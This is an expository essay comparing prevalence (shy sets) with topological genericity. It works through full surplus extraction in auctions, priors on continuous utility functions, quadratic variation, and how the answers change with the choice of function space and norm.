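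Shy sets can still be large in other ways. The continuous functions with one-dimensional graphs form a shy set, but this set is also residual, and so is its translate by any continuous function f. The set and its translate therefore have a function in common. Bayart and Heurteaux conclude that every continuous function is the difference of two functions with one-dimensional graphs.

### Can a seller take all the buyers' surplus?

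Economists have used both notions to answer a question about auctions, with opposite results. A seller offers one object to several buyers. Each buyer knows what the object is worth to them and the seller does not, which normally lets buyers keep some of the surplus. Crémer and McLean showed in the 1980s that the seller can often take all of it if the buyers' valuations are correlated.

Suppose two buyers each value the object at 1 or 2, with equal probability, and each thinks the other has the same valuation with probability 2/3. The seller holds a second-price auction, in which the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. A buyer with valuation 2 gains 1 if the other's valuation is 1, so the expected gain is 1/3. A buyer with valuation 1 gains nothing.

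Now the seller requires every bidder to accept a bet. The bidder receives 1/3 if the other bids 1 and pays 2/3 if the other bids 2. The expected cost of the bet is

- (1/3)(2/3) − (2/3)(1/3) = 0 for a buyer with valuation 1, and
- (2/3)(2/3) − (1/3)(1/3) = 1/3 for a buyer with valuation 2.

The bet takes exactly what each buyer expected to gain. It gives nobody a reason to lie, because a buyer's own bid does not affect it.

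This works only because buyers with different valuations have different beliefs about the other buyer. If the valuations were independent, any bet would have the same expected cost for both types of buyer, and the seller could not take one type's gain without driving the other away. A buyer's type consists of a valuation and beliefs about the other buyers. Full extraction requires that, with probability one, types with the same beliefs have the same valuation, a condition Heifetz and Neeman call "beliefs determine preferences". This condition is not sufficient. With finitely many types, the seller also needs each type's beliefs to differ from every weighted average of the beliefs of that buyer's other types.

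Crémer and McLean fixed the number of types in advance and found that full extraction is generic. Heifetz and Neeman object to fixing the number. In this literature a prior is a probability distribution over the buyers' types. A seller who considers two priors possible should also be able to hold a mixture of them, but mixing two priors with two types per buyer can give a prior with four. They therefore consider convex families of priors, and argue as follows:

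1. Suppose that the family contains a prior q under which beliefs do not determine preferences. Some buyer then has types with the same beliefs but different valuations, and these types have positive probability.
2. Mix q with any other prior p, giving q a positive weight, however small. The troublesome types still have positive probability, and their beliefs are unchanged because beliefs are part of a type. So the mixture does not allow full extraction.
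3. Conversely, if beliefs determine preferences under two priors, they also do so under any mixture of the two. The priors with this property therefore form a face of the family, and q lies outside it.
4. By the lemma on faces, this face is finitely shy, and so are the priors that allow full extraction, which all lie in it.

A single exception thus makes full extraction negligible throughout the family. This is a strong conclusion, and another application of the same lemma shows why we should be careful with it. The probability distributions on the real line that give a particular number z probability zero form a face. So, as Heifetz and Neeman point out, almost every distribution gives z positive probability, and every normal distribution is an exception. They add that the distributions giving z positive probability are topologically large too, but they prove this only for the weaker property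 that every interval around z has positive probability. In fact, for each n, the distributions that give z probability at least 1/n form a closed set with no interior, because we can always move the probability slightly away from z. A topologically generic distribution therefore gives z probability zero.

Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, reach the opposite conclusion about auctions, that the priors allowing full extraction are topologically generic. They use the topology of weak convergence, in which priors with finitely many types are dense, so Crémer and McLean's result gives a dense set of priors that allow full extraction. Chen and Xiong also show that a suitable mechanism that extracts all but ε of the expected surplus under one prior does so under every prior close enough to it. So for each ε, an open dense set of priors allows the seller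 to extract all but ε, and the intersection of these sets is residual.

The two results are compatible because they rely on different small changes. Heifetz and Neeman mix in a small probability of a situation in which extraction fails. Chen and Xiong's topology also permits small changes to the beliefs themselves. If the valuations in the example are independent, raising the probability that the two buyers have the same valuation from 0.5 to 0.501 makes full extraction possible. But the seller has to pay each buyer about 124.50 if the other bids 1 and charge about 125 if the other bids 2, even though the object is worth at most 2.

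Chen and Xiong's conclusion also depends on how we measure the distance between priors. Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Supplement to "Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction"*, prove that it reverses under the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two priors give to the same event. Suppose one buyer values the object at 0 and the other values it at 1 or 1/2, with the same beliefs in both cases. Any prior that gives this situation positive probability rules out full extraction. The set of these priors is open, because a small enough change in total variation leaves the probability positive, and dense, because we can mix the situation into any prior with arbitrarily small weight. Heifetz and Neeman's result holds under both distances.

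### Belief functions instead of priors

Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017), in *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction*, give a different argument for the topological side. A belief function is a continuous map from a buyer's types to that buyer's beliefs about the others. If each buyer has infinitely many types and the types form a compact metric space, then for any ε > 0, a residual set of belief functions lets the seller extract all but ε of the surplus from every type. This holds under either distance between beliefs. Chen and Xiong bound only the average loss, and their method requires that individual buyers can be excluded, so it fails for a public good from which nobody can be excluded.

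An earlier version, *The Genericity of the McAfee-Reny Condition for Full Surplus Extraction* (Gizatulina and Hellwig, 2015), explains the result geometrically. A curve in the plane may cross itself in a way that no small change can prevent, but in three dimensions a small change separates the strands. Belief functions take values in an infinite-dimensional space, which leaves room to keep the beliefs of different types apart. Full extraction also requires that no type's beliefs be an average of the beliefs of other types. In finitely many dimensions, this can fail robustly. If a curve in the plane passes through the three corners of a triangle and also through its interior, every sufficiently close curve does the same for a slightly different triangle. In infinitely many dimensions, there is always another direction in which to move a belief so that it is no longer an average of the others.

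Gizatulina and Hellwig also question the choice of a convex family. Heifetz and Neeman fix a family that contains an exception and ask how common full extraction is within it, whereas Gizatulina and Hellwig ask how common such families are. They argue that, for a given sequence of type spaces, the families that contain no exception form a residual set. This answer is again topological, so it will not persuade someone who rejects residual sets as a measure of size.

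### What a modeller should conclude

None of these theorems estimates the seller's expected revenue. Suppose that the buyers' valuations are correlated as in the first example with probability 0.999 and independent with probability 0.001, and that the buyers know which case they are in. Heifetz and Neeman's argument implies that full extraction is impossible. But the seller can ask the buyers which case it is, cancel the sale if they disagree, and otherwise use the bet in the correlated case and the best mechanism in the independent case, where it earns 1.5 out of a surplus of 1.75. The expected loss is 0.00025, or about 0.015% of the surplus.

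Heifetz and Neeman conjecture that, for small ε, the set of priors that let the seller extract at least a share 1 − ε of the surplus is not shy, and neither is the set of priors that don't. Chen and Xiong's open sets support the first claim, because a relatively shy set contains no ball. If the conjecture is right, prevalence can't settle in general whether the seller can take nearly everything, which is the practical question.

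The topological results do not make extraction likely either. Gizatulina and Hellwig agree with Heifetz and Neeman that it is unlikely in practice, but because sellers know too little about buyers' beliefs. With bets of about 125, a small error about those beliefs can matter a lot. If the probability that the valuations are the same is 0.51 instead of the 0.501 that the seller assumed, a buyer with valuation 1 expects to gain about 2.25 from the bet, while a buyer with valuation 2 expects to lose about 2.25 overall and does not take part.

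A modeller who writes "generically" should therefore name the notion, the space and, for a topological claim, the distance. When the two notions disagree, the modeller should ask which small changes represent the uncertainty in the problem. If the uncertainty is about what buyers believe, it is better to model that uncertainty explicitly than to choose between residual and prevalent sets.

In *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018) assume that the seller knows only a set of possible beliefs for each type. Full extraction can still work if these sets are small enough, but it fails if two types who stand to gain different amounts v > w could both hold the same belief π. The expected cost under π of the contract meant for the second type must be at most w, or that type would refuse it, but at least v, or the first type would profit by choosing it.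 Small changes to the sets usually leave overlapping sets overlapping and separate sets separate. They find that full extraction is then neither generically possible nor generically impossible, in both the topological and the measure-theoretic sense.

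## The case that only a probability measure supports probability claims

Hunt and colleagues ask when we should call a property of functions virtually certain, and they recommend prevalence to anyone who wants "a probabilistic result on the likelihood of a given property". One objection is that likelihoods need a probability measure, and the definition of a prevalent set doesn't single one out. A witness measure is a probability measure, but we choose it to suit the exceptions we want to dismiss, not because anyone believes utility functions arise that way.

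The objection would be pedantic for utility functions on finitely many outcomes because, as Stinchcombe notes, a set in Rᵏ is shy exactly when a nondegenerate normal distribution gives it probability zero. In C[0,1], however, a normal distribution can give a shy set probability one.

### Certain under the prior, but shy

Because compact sets are shy, every prior on C[0,1] gives probability zero to some prevalent set. For any sequence of priors P₁, P₂, P₃, …, some prevalent set has probability zero under all of them, because a set with probability zero under the mixture P₁/2 + P₂/4 + P₃/8 + … has probability zero under each prior.

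Under Wiener measure, for instance, the prevalent property u(0) ≠ 0 has probability zero. Elekes and Nagy observe that many results about "most" continuous functions show only that the exceptions have Wiener measure zero, which does not imply that they are shy, although the same methods often prove that they are.

We can mend this example by drawing the starting value at random. It is harder to mend the disagreement about how rough the paths are. Divide the cake into 2ⁿ equal steps and add up the squared changes in utility from one step to the next:

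Vₙ(u) = Σ (u(k/2ⁿ) − u((k−1)/2ⁿ))², summed over k = 1, …, 2ⁿ.

The quadratic variation of u along these partitions is the limit of Vₙ(u) as n grows, if that limit exists. For u(x) = x, each change is 1/2ⁿ, so Vₙ(u) = 1/2ⁿ and the quadratic variation is 0. For a Brownian path, the changes are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1/2ⁿ, so Vₙ has mean 1 and variance 2/2ⁿ. By Chebyshev's inequality, Vₙ differs from 1 by more than ε with probability at most 2/(2ⁿε²). These bounds have a finite sum over n, so with probability one Vₙ differs from 1 by more than ε for only finitely many n. A Brownian path therefore has quadratic variation 1 with probability one.

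Let Q be the set of all continuous functions with quadratic variation 1. To prove that Q is shy, pick one function w in Q and take the line of its multiples as a probe. For any continuous f,

Vₙ(f + tw) = Vₙ(f) + 2tCₙ + t²Vₙ(w),

where Cₙ is the sum of the products of the corresponding changes in f and w. This is a quadratic in t, and its leading coefficient Vₙ(w) tends to 1. Suppose that f + tw belonged to Q for three different values of t. The quadratics would then tend to 1 at three points. Three values determine a quadratic, so the coefficients would tend to those of the constant 1, and the leading coefficient would tend to 0 instead of 1. At most two values of t can therefore put f + tw in Q. For f = 0 they are 1 and −1.

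For almost every continuous function u, Vₙ(u) is not even bounded as n grows. The functions for which it is bounded form a vector subspace, because the square root of Vₙ satisfies the triangle inequality. To construct a continuous function g outside this subspace, let g zigzag between 0 and 1/j on the interval from 1/2ʲ to 2/2ʲ, in 2ʲ steps of width 1/4ʲ, for each j. These steps alone contribute 2ʲ/j² to V₂ⱼ(g), which grows without limit, and g is continuous at 0 because the heights 1/j tend to 0. The subspace is therefore proper, and because it is also Borel, it is shy. But Vₙ is bounded with probability one under Brownian motion on any scale and under any prior on smooth functions. Someone who bet that a Brownian utility function has unbounded Vₙ, because almost every continuous function does, would therefore lose with probability one.

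Every prior has a limit of this kind on the roughness of its draws:

1. For a continuous u, the average squared change Vₙ(u)/2ⁿ tends to 0 as n grows.
2. Fix a prior. For each k, there is an nₖ such that the average exceeds 1/k at some n ≥ nₖ with probability below 1/2ᵏ. We can choose the nₖ to be increasing and set bₙ = 1/k for n from nₖ up to nₖ₊₁. Then bₙ tends to 0, and with probability one the average is at most bₙ for all large n.
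3. The functions whose averages stay below some constant multiple of bₙ form a Borel subspace. A zigzag function with fine enough steps lies outside it, so the subspace is proper and therefore shy.

With probability one, a draw from the prior belongs to this shy subspace. Almost every continuous function is too rough to belong to it.

### Too many sets that are not shy

These examples also rule out a nonzero σ-finite measure under which every shy set is null, because such a measure has the same null sets as some probability measure. Solecki (1996) proved in *On Haar null sets* that an abelian Polish group has an uncountable family of disjoint sets that are not shy exactly when it is not locally compact. A σ-finite measure can give positive measure to only countably many disjoint sets, so on such a group it cannot give positive measure to every Borel set that is not shy.

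Elekes and Nagy give an explicit family for sequences of integers, which we can adapt to shares of a cake. For each set A of positive whole numbers, let T(A) be the set of continuous utility functions for which

- u(1/n) ≥ u(0) when n belongs to A, and
- u(1/n) < u(0) when it does not.

The set A therefore records which of the shares 1, 1/2, 1/3, … the agent likes at least as much as getting nothing. There are uncountably many possible choices of A, and different choices give disjoint sets T(A).

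None of these sets is shy. Take any probability measure on C[0,1] and a compact set K of positive probability. Let Mₙ be the largest value of |u(1/n) − u(0)| over u in K. Because K is compact, Mₙ tends to 0, so there is a continuous function v with v(0) = 0 that equals Mₙ at 1/n when n belongs to A and −Mₙ − 1/n when it does not. Adding v to any function in K gives a function in T(A), so K lies inside a translate of T(A). That translate therefore has positive probability, and the measure is not a witness to the shyness of T(A).

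Any σ-finite measure therefore assigns zero to all but countably many of the sets T(A). None of these sets is shy, so no σ-finite measure has exactly the shy sets as its null sets.

If we don't require σ-finiteness, a trivial measure has exactly the shy Borel sets as its null sets. It assigns 0 to every shy Borel set and infinity to every other Borel set. This is a measure because a countable union of shy sets is shy, but it contains no information beyond which Borel sets are shy.

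Sets that are not shy also overlap in ways that sets of positive volume cannot. In Rⁿ, if two Borel sets have positive volume, we can always shift one of them so that they overlap in a set of positive volume. Matoušková and Zelený (2003), in *A note on intersections of non-Haar null sets*, proved that this fails in every abelian Polish group that is not locally compact. The cake provides an example. Let G be the set of utility functions for which every share 1/n is at least as good as nothing, and B the set for which none of these shares is better than nothing. Neither is shy, since G is one of the sets T(A) and B contains another. If a function u lies in both B and the translate G + v, then

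v(1/n) − v(0) ≤ u(1/n) − u(0) ≤ 0 for every n.

The left side tends to 0, and we can choose a continuous function g for which g(1/n) − g(0) tends to 0 more slowly. For any f, at most one function of the form f + tg can then satisfy these inequalities for every n, so the overlap is shy for every v.

### Lonely points

Stinchcombe proved in 2001 that, however broad a prior is and whatever rate of approach is fixed in advance, its draws do not come close to almost every utility function at that rate. This counts against defending prevalence on the grounds that it agrees with probability approximately, if not exactly.

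Suppose utility functions are drawn independently from a prior, and stage n checks whether any of the first Nₙ draws lies within rₙ of a given function u. The radii rₙ tend to 0 and the sample sizes Nₙ tend to infinity. For every prior, however slowly the radii shrink and however quickly the samples grow, almost every u, in the sense of prevalence, has a draw within rₙ at only finitely many stages, with probability one.

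With finitely many outcomes, loneliness is easy to avoid. Suppose the outcomes are tea, coffee and water, and their utilities are independent standard normal variables. A ball of radius 1/n around a point u has probability about c/n³, where c depends on u. With n⁴ draws at stage n, about cn of them land in the ball on average. The probability that none does shrinks exponentially in n, so for any given point, with probability one, at least one draw lands within 1/n of it at all but finitely many stages.

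Stinchcombe's main tool is a lemma about approximately flat sets, which lie within any chosen distance of some finite-dimensional subspace. Every compact set is approximately flat. In Rᵏ, the points within ε of a d-dimensional subspace make up a proportion of the unit ball of order ε^(k−d). When the whole space is infinite-dimensional, infinitely many directions remain however large d is. In C[0,1] we can prove the theorem directly, using the tents of height 1 that do not overlap:

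1. For each n, choose a compact set Kₙ large enough to contain all of the first Nₙ draws with probability at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ. With probability one, Kₙ contains them at all but finitely many stages. A function that is not lonely must therefore lie within rₙ of Kₙ for infinitely many n.
2. To find a witness for the set of these functions, let e be a random sum of tents of heights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For the jth term, pick one of the first Mⱼ tents at random and multiply it by 1/2ʲ.
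3. The possible jth terms are at distance 1/2ʲ from one another. Once rₙ is below 1/2ʲ⁺³, finitely many balls of radius 1/2ʲ⁺² cover all the points within rₙ of Kₙ. Wherever we move these balls, each contains at most one of the possible jth terms. So for any f, the probability that f + e lies within rₙ of Kₙ is at most the number of balls divided by Mⱼ.
4. We need the jth term for only finitely many n, because the radii eventually become small enough for the next term. We can therefore choose Mⱼ so large that these probabilities add up to at most 1/2ʲ. Their sum over all n is then finite, so with probability one f + e lies within rₙ of Kₙ for only finitely many n. Since f was arbitrary, the distribution of e is a witness.

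The theorem also limits how much probability a prior can place near a typical function. Let φ(r) be any positive increasing function, however fast it falls to 0 as r shrinks. For almost every u, the ball of radius r around u has probability below φ(r) once r is small enough. Otherwise, if sample sizes grew fast enough, draws from the prior would keep landing in ever smaller balls around u, which the theorem rules out for almost every u. These probabilities are tiny even for ordinary priors. Under Wiener measure, the ball of radius 0.1 around the zero function has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁴, and no other ball of that radius has a higher probability.

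Some priors give every ball positive probability, so their draws can still land in any fixed ball. Under such a prior, for any single u, we can choose radii that shrink slowly enough for draws to keep landing in the balls around u. But any one sequence of radii and sample sizes works for at most a shy set of functions.

### Reading a prevalence theorem as a claim about noise

Defenders of prevalence can accept all of this and still rely on the convolution argument. If a property is prevalent, we can blur any prior by adding an independent error drawn from a witness for the set of exceptions, and the blurred prior will give the property probability one.

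For the set Q of functions with quadratic variation 1, let u be a Brownian path and add tw, where w is the fixed function and t is uniform between 0 and 0.01. The sum has quadratic variation 1 + t² with probability one, so the probability of Q falls from one to zero. But the added term is very hard to detect. Even at t = 0.01 the quadratic variation is 1.0001, and the standard deviation of Vₙ falls below 0.0001 only when we divide the cake into more than 200 million steps. Nobody knows an agent's tastes precisely enough to favour the original prior over the blurred one.

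A critic can reply that saying Q has probability zero is then just as arbitrary, because some small errors have the opposite effect. A strongly mean-reverting version of Brownian motion also has quadratic variation 1, but it very probably stays close to 0. If we add it to a smooth utility function, the sum lies in Q with probability one. However, adding tw gives Q probability zero under every prior, while no single error distribution can give Q probability one under every prior. Such a distribution would be a witness for the complement of Q, so the whole space would be the union of two shy sets, which is impossible. This asymmetry favors prevalence when we know nothing about the prior, but it does not help when we have reason to expect one kind of error rather than another.

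One error distribution can work for countably many properties at once, because countably many shy sets have a common witness. For example, it can rule out every tie between rational shares and every tie for the best lottery on each of countably many menus. But no single error distribution works for all prevalent properties. The blurred prior is itself a prior, so the roughness of its draws is also limited. Rougher noise raises the limit, but almost every continuous function still exceeds it.

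It therefore matters whether the properties or the noise are chosen first. Given any countable list of prevalent properties, we can find noise under which they all hold with probability one. But if the noise is already fixed, some prevalent properties fail with probability one. A theorem that a property is prevalent guarantees that suitable noise exists, but it doesn't establish whether real utility functions contain such noise.

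### When the noise is credible

When the proof uses a probe, the noise may depend on the rest of the utility function. An example is the theorem that almost every utility function has a single best share. Write u = g + tx, where t = u(1) − u(0) is the value of the whole cake compared with nothing, and g is what remains of the utility function after removing this overall slope. For each g, only countably many values of t produce two or more best shares. The best share is therefore unique with probability one if t has a density conditional on g, even if that density varies with g. This condition means that among agents who are alike in every other respect, the overall appetite for cake varies continuously.

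Some familiar priors meet this condition without added noise. For a Brownian path, t is the path's final value, which is normal and independent of g, so a Brownian utility function has a single best share with probability one. The condition also holds for a polynomial of degree at most n whose coefficients have a joint density. In these cases the critic and the defender of prevalence can agree, because the critic has a specific probability measure and the prevalence theorem provides most of the proof.

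The condition is plausible for appetites, which depend on many small influences that vary by degrees. It still holds when there are further independent influences, because adding them to a witness gives another witness.

Other theorems need much less plausible noise. Hunt's proof that almost every continuous function is nowhere differentiable adds random multiples of two functions, each a sum of waves in which the kth wave oscillates 2ᵏ⁻¹ times between no cake and the whole cake. The 100th wave oscillates more times than there are atoms in a one-kilogram cake. I see no reason to think that tastes vary at that scale, so the theorem is no evidence that an actual agent's utility function is probably nowhere differentiable. Bochi and Zhang's theorem on periodic long-run behaviour also requires independent random adjustments for infinitely many blocks of symbols, although this is less far-fetched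 if the system does distinguish all those blocks. The probe or witness in a proof is worth examining because it shows what kind of variation would justify a probability claim.

Even a random slope is not always credible. If people rate outcomes in whole numbers from 1 to 10, the ratings have no density, and any eleven outcomes must include a tie. If an agent cares only about the amount of cake, the left and right halves of a uniform cake are equally good, and noise that separated them would contradict the description of the agent. The same is true of two equally profitable plans for a company that ranks plans only by profit.

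Noise is also a poor assumption when someone chooses a function because it has an exceptional property. A result of Stinchcombe on Bayesian learning illustrates this for priors instead of utility functions. Suppose a statistician observes independent draws from an unknown distribution θ that gives every whole number positive probability. The statistician starts with a prior over such distributions and updates it by Bayes' rule. Updating is consistent if, with probability one, the posterior eventually concentrates around θ.

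A prior for which this fails is easy to construct. For example, it can put 1% of its probability on some other distribution θ′ that also gives every number positive probability, and 99% on distributions that give zero probability to every number above 1,000. Sooner or later a number above 1,000 appears, and from then on the statistician is certain of θ′, whatever θ is. The 1% could be any smaller positive amount, which is how Stinchcombe shows that priors whose posteriors converge to a wrong answer are dense.

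For almost every prior, in the relative sense, updating behaves even worse. The posterior probability of every nonempty open set of distributions comes arbitrarily close to one infinitely often, so the statistician keeps becoming nearly certain of one answer and then of a very different one. Freedman proved a topological version of this result in 1965. Stinchcombe had hoped that the problem would disappear under prevalence, since residual sets can be shy, but it did not.

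However, Doob proved that every prior over distributions on the whole numbers gives probability one to the distributions for which its updating is consistent. In the example, the statistician would learn θ′ if it were the truth, and also almost all of the truncated distributions. This is compatible with Stinchcombe's theorem, which fixes θ and varies the prior, because Doob's theorem fixes the prior and varies θ. Stinchcombe's theorem would predict failure for a statistician whose prior contained suitable random contamination, but not for one who deliberately picks a prior that has been proved consistent, even though such priors form a shy set.

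Even when the noise is credible, its size matters, and prevalence puts no condition on that size. Suppose that a utility function g gives the share 1/3 an advantage of 0.005 over the share 1/2, and that we add tx with t uniform between 0 and 0.06. The advantage becomes 0.005 − t/6, which lies between −0.005 and 0.005. An exact tie has probability zero, but the utilities of the two shares are within 0.005 of each other with probability one. If t is uniform between 0 and 6 instead, the probability that they are this close is at most 1%, whatever g is. The exceptions to the prevalence theorem are the same in both cases, so we need the distribution of t to know how often an agent will be nearly indifferent.

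## How the answer depends on the choice of space and scale

With three outcomes, each utility function is a point in R³, and every norm on R³ gives the same sets of volume zero, so the meaning of "almost every utility function" doesn't depend on a choice of space. With a continuum of outcomes, people who accept the same definition of prevalence can still disagree about what is true of almost every utility function because they have chosen different function spaces or norms. The scale of utility causes a separate difficulty, because many utility functions represent the same ranking of outcomes, and prevalence depends on adding utility functions together.

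### The space of functions

For almost every function in C[0,1], there is no range of shares over which the agent's utility steadily rises or steadily falls. In C¹[0,1], the space of functions with a continuous derivative, every function except the constants has such a range, because u′ is nonzero at some share and keeps its sign nearby. The choice of space therefore reverses the answer for "almost every utility function", even though the question concerns only how the agent ranks the shares.

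The two results don't contradict each other, because C¹[0,1] is a shy subset of C[0,1], and a property that holds for almost every continuous function can fail for every function in a shy set. The smooth functions are also dense in C[0,1], so for any continuous utility function there is a smooth one that differs from it by less than 0.001 at every share. Measurements of limited accuracy therefore can't determine which space an agent's utility function belongs to.

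Topological genericity has the same problem, because the smooth functions are meagre in C[0,1] as well as shy.

Any proper subspace that is a Borel set is shy in the larger space, because a function outside it spans a probe. So C²[0,1] is shy in C¹[0,1], which is shy in C[0,1], which is in turn shy in L²[0,1], the space of square-integrable functions. How smooth almost every function is depends on which of these spaces we start from. Fraysse and Jaffard (2006), in *How smooth is almost every function in a Sobolev space?*, measure smoothness at a point x₀ by the Hölder exponent. This is roughly the largest α for which some polynomial stays within a constant multiple of |x − x₀|^α of the function near x₀. A kink has exponent 1, and a cusp such as √|x − x₀| has exponent 1/2. For functions on the real line, their results and an earlier one by Hunt include the following:

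- Almost every square-integrable function is unbounded on every interval.
- In the Hölder space of order s, almost every function has exponent exactly s at every point.
- Among square-integrable functions whose derivative is also square-integrable, the exponents of almost every function range from 1/2 to 1, and the points with exponent H form a set of dimension 2H − 1.

In each case, almost every function is about as rough as the space allows.

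For functions with a square-integrable derivative, the answer also depends on whether we fix the point first. Almost every such function has exponent 1 at almost every point, but for any fixed point, almost every such function has exponent 1/2 there. No prior could give probability one to the first property and, for each fixed point, to the second. By Fubini's theorem, a random function that had exponent 1/2 with probability one at each fixed point would, with probability one, have exponent 1/2 at almost every point. Both statements can be true for prevalence because Fubini's theorem fails there, as Fraysse and Jaffard note.

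Some claims hold in all the usual spaces of continuous functions. For any continuous f, f + tx has two or more best shares for only countably many t. The function x belongs to C¹[0,1], C²[0,1] and the space of polynomials of degree at most 5, so the multiples of x serve as a probe in each of these spaces and show that almost every function there has a single best share. In general, a witness that works in a large space also works in a smaller one that contains all its draws, because there are fewer translates to check. The theorem that almost every continuous function is monotone on no interval does not carry over to C¹[0,1], because its probe consists of multiples of a function with infinite total variation, and C¹[0,1] contains no such function.

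Fraysse and Jaffard recommend prevalence partly because it "does not allow a specific measure to play a particular role". A critic can reply that the space now plays that role. Choosing a space is a weaker commitment than choosing a prior, since it only determines which functions are possible and which are close together. But the choice of space can still decide the answer, as the question about monotonicity shows.

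### Spaces that are too large or too small

Stinchcombe warns that a set can look small because the space is too large, or large because the space is too small. Suppose a statistical method works only when a population's mean equals its standard deviation. Among all pairs of positive values for the two, the equal pairs form a line with zero area, so the method fails for almost every pair. That result doesn't help someone who knows that the two are equal, as they might be in some counting processes.

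The straight-line utility functions a + bx are an example of a space that is too small. Almost every one has its best share at 0 or 1, but in C[0,1] this property is neither prevalent nor shy. It is not prevalent because it fails throughout a small ball around a tent with its peak at 1/2. To see that it is not shy, let K be any compact set of continuous functions, and let m(x) be the largest value of u(x) − u(1) over u in K. Then m is continuous and m(1) = 0, so subtracting m from every function in K gives continuous functions that all have 1 as a best share. The set of functions for which 1 is a best share therefore contains a translate of every compact set, so no probability measure can be a witness to its shyness.

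Relative shyness lets a modeller work inside a convex set instead of the whole space, but the modeller still has to choose the set.

Stinchcombe's own example of a space that may be too large comes from regression. Let f(x) be the average satisfaction of people who receive the share x. A statistician estimates f by a sum of known functions e₁, e₂, e₃, …, using more terms as more data arrive. Even if the coefficients are exactly right, leaving out the later terms causes an error. Can the statistician rely on this error to shrink at some known rate rₙ, up to a constant factor? For any rₙ that tends to 0, however slowly, only a shy set of functions f allows this. When the eₖ are an orthonormal basis of L²[0,1], the proof is short:

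1. Write f = β₁e₁ + β₂e₂ + …. If the statistician uses κₙ terms at stage n, the error is the square root of the sum of βₖ² over all k > κₙ.
2. These errors satisfy the triangle inequality, so the functions whose errors stay below some constant multiple of rₙ form a vector subspace.
3. The subspace is proper, because we can choose square-summable coefficients whose tails shrink more slowly than rₙ.
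4. It is also Borel, so it is shy.

Stinchcombe's theorem also covers splines, kernel estimators and neural networks, where the functions an estimator can produce need not form a subspace.

Stinchcombe notes that the theorem holds in every separable Banach space, including C¹[0,1], so it still applies if we assume that f is smooth. However, the meaning of "error" changes with the space, because the usual norm on C¹[0,1] counts errors in the slope as well as in the height of the graph. If |f′| is at most L, joining the points of the graph at 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 by straight lines gives an approximation within L/(2n) of f everywhere. So if we measure error by height alone, every function in C¹[0,1] has an approximation error of at most order 1/n. If we also count the slope, only a shy set of functions in C¹[0,1] achieves that rate, or any other rate fixed in advance.

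Stinchcombe objects that shrinking the space may leave it incomplete. The vertical distances between smooth estimates can shrink toward zero as the estimates approach a function with a kink, which is not in C¹[0,1]. A statistician who wants a guaranteed rate of convergence therefore has to assume that the true f is smooth, and a proof that the estimates converge to f then depends on that assumption.

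### One set in four spaces

Even when a set is easy to describe, whether it is shy can depend on the norm. Suppose the outcomes are numbered 1, 2, 3, … and the status quo has utility 0. Let P be the set of utility functions with no negative values, so that an agent whose utility function is in P considers no outcome worse than the status quo. *Haar-$\mathcal I$ sets* (2018) shows that P is shy in some standard sequence spaces but not in others.

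In the space c₀, utilities tend to 0 along the list, and the norm is the largest absolute value. P contains no ball in c₀, because every sequence in P has entries arbitrarily close to 0, and a tiny change makes one of them negative. But P is not shy:

1. Let K be a compact subset of c₀, and let mₙ be the largest value of |uₙ| over all u in K.
2. For any ε > 0, finitely many balls of radius ε cover K. Far enough along the list, the entries of all their centres are below ε in absolute value, so every mₙ is below 2ε. Hence mₙ tends to 0, and the sequence m belongs to c₀.
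3. Adding m to every member of K leaves no negative entries, so K + m lies in P.
4. Every probability measure on c₀ gives some compact set K positive probability. This K lies in the translate P − m, so the measure is not a witness.

In the space ℓ², the utilities have a finite sum of squares, and the norm is the square root of that sum. Here P is shy, and the witness resembles the one for probability distributions on the natural numbers:

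1. Divide the outcomes into blocks, with 2ⁿ outcomes in the nth block for n = 1, 2, 3, ….
2. Form a random sequence e by drawing one outcome from each block and putting −1/n on the outcome from the nth block. All other entries are 0. The squares add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite, so e belongs to ℓ².
3. Fix any v in ℓ². If e belongs to P + v, then e − v has no negative entries, so v is at most −1/n at the outcome drawn from the nth block.
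4. At most n²‖v‖² outcomes can have so low a value of v. The probability of drawing one of them from the nth block is therefore at most n²‖v‖²/2ⁿ, which tends to 0.
5. The condition must hold for every n, so e belongs to P + v with probability zero.

The proof fails in c₀ because of the sequence v that equals −1/n throughout the nth block. Since v tends to 0, it belongs to c₀, and P + v always contains e. But v does not belong to ℓ², because the squares of its terms add up to 2/1 + 4/4 + 8/9 + 16/16 + …, which is infinite.

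Almost every utility function in ℓ² therefore assigns at least one outcome a lower utility than the status quo. In c₀, neither this property nor its negation holds for almost every utility function. Each space in the table contains the one above it, but P is not always larger in the larger space.

| Condition on the utilities u₁, u₂, u₃, … | Size of P |
|---|---|
| u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + … is finite | Shy |
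| uₙ tends to 0 | Not shy, but contains no ball |
| uₙ tends to some limit | Contains a ball |
| u₁²/2 + u₂²/4 + u₃²/8 + … is finite | Shy |

In the space where utilities may tend to any limit, with the largest absolute value as the norm, P contains the ball of radius 1 around (1, 1, 1, …). In the last space, with the square root of the weighted sum as the norm, dividing the nth utility by 2^(n/2) is a linear map onto ℓ² that preserves distances and signs, so P is shy again. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, … belongs to all four spaces, so we could know an agent's utility function exactly and still not know which space to use.

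### Convex sets and reflexive spaces

P is a closed convex set, and a theorem of Eva Matoušková says that every closed convex set with no interior is shy exactly when the space is reflexive. The dual of a Banach space X consists of the continuous linear functions from X to the real numbers, and the second dual is the dual of the dual. Each x in X determines a member of the second dual, which sends each function in the dual to its value at x. X is reflexive if the second dual has no other members. The spaces ℓ² and L²[0,1] are reflexive, while c₀ and C[0,1] are not.

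Matoušková (2001), in *Translating finite sets into convex sets*, proved that a separable Banach space is reflexive if and only if every closed convex subset with empty interior is Haar-null. Matoušková and Stegall (1996), in *A characterization of reflexive Banach spaces*, had already established one direction by showing that every nonreflexive separable space contains a closed convex set with empty interior that includes a translate of each compact set. Matoušková (1997), in *Convexity and Haar null sets*, had proved the other direction for superreflexive spaces, a smaller class that includes ℓ².

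The 2001 proof uses finite sets. If C is a closed, bounded, convex set with empty interior in a reflexive space, then for every δ > 0 there is a finite set F of arbitrarily small diameter such that C contains at most a proportion δ of the points of any translate of F. The uniform distribution on F therefore gives every translate of C probability at most δ. The existence of such distributions for every δ is enough to show that C is shy.

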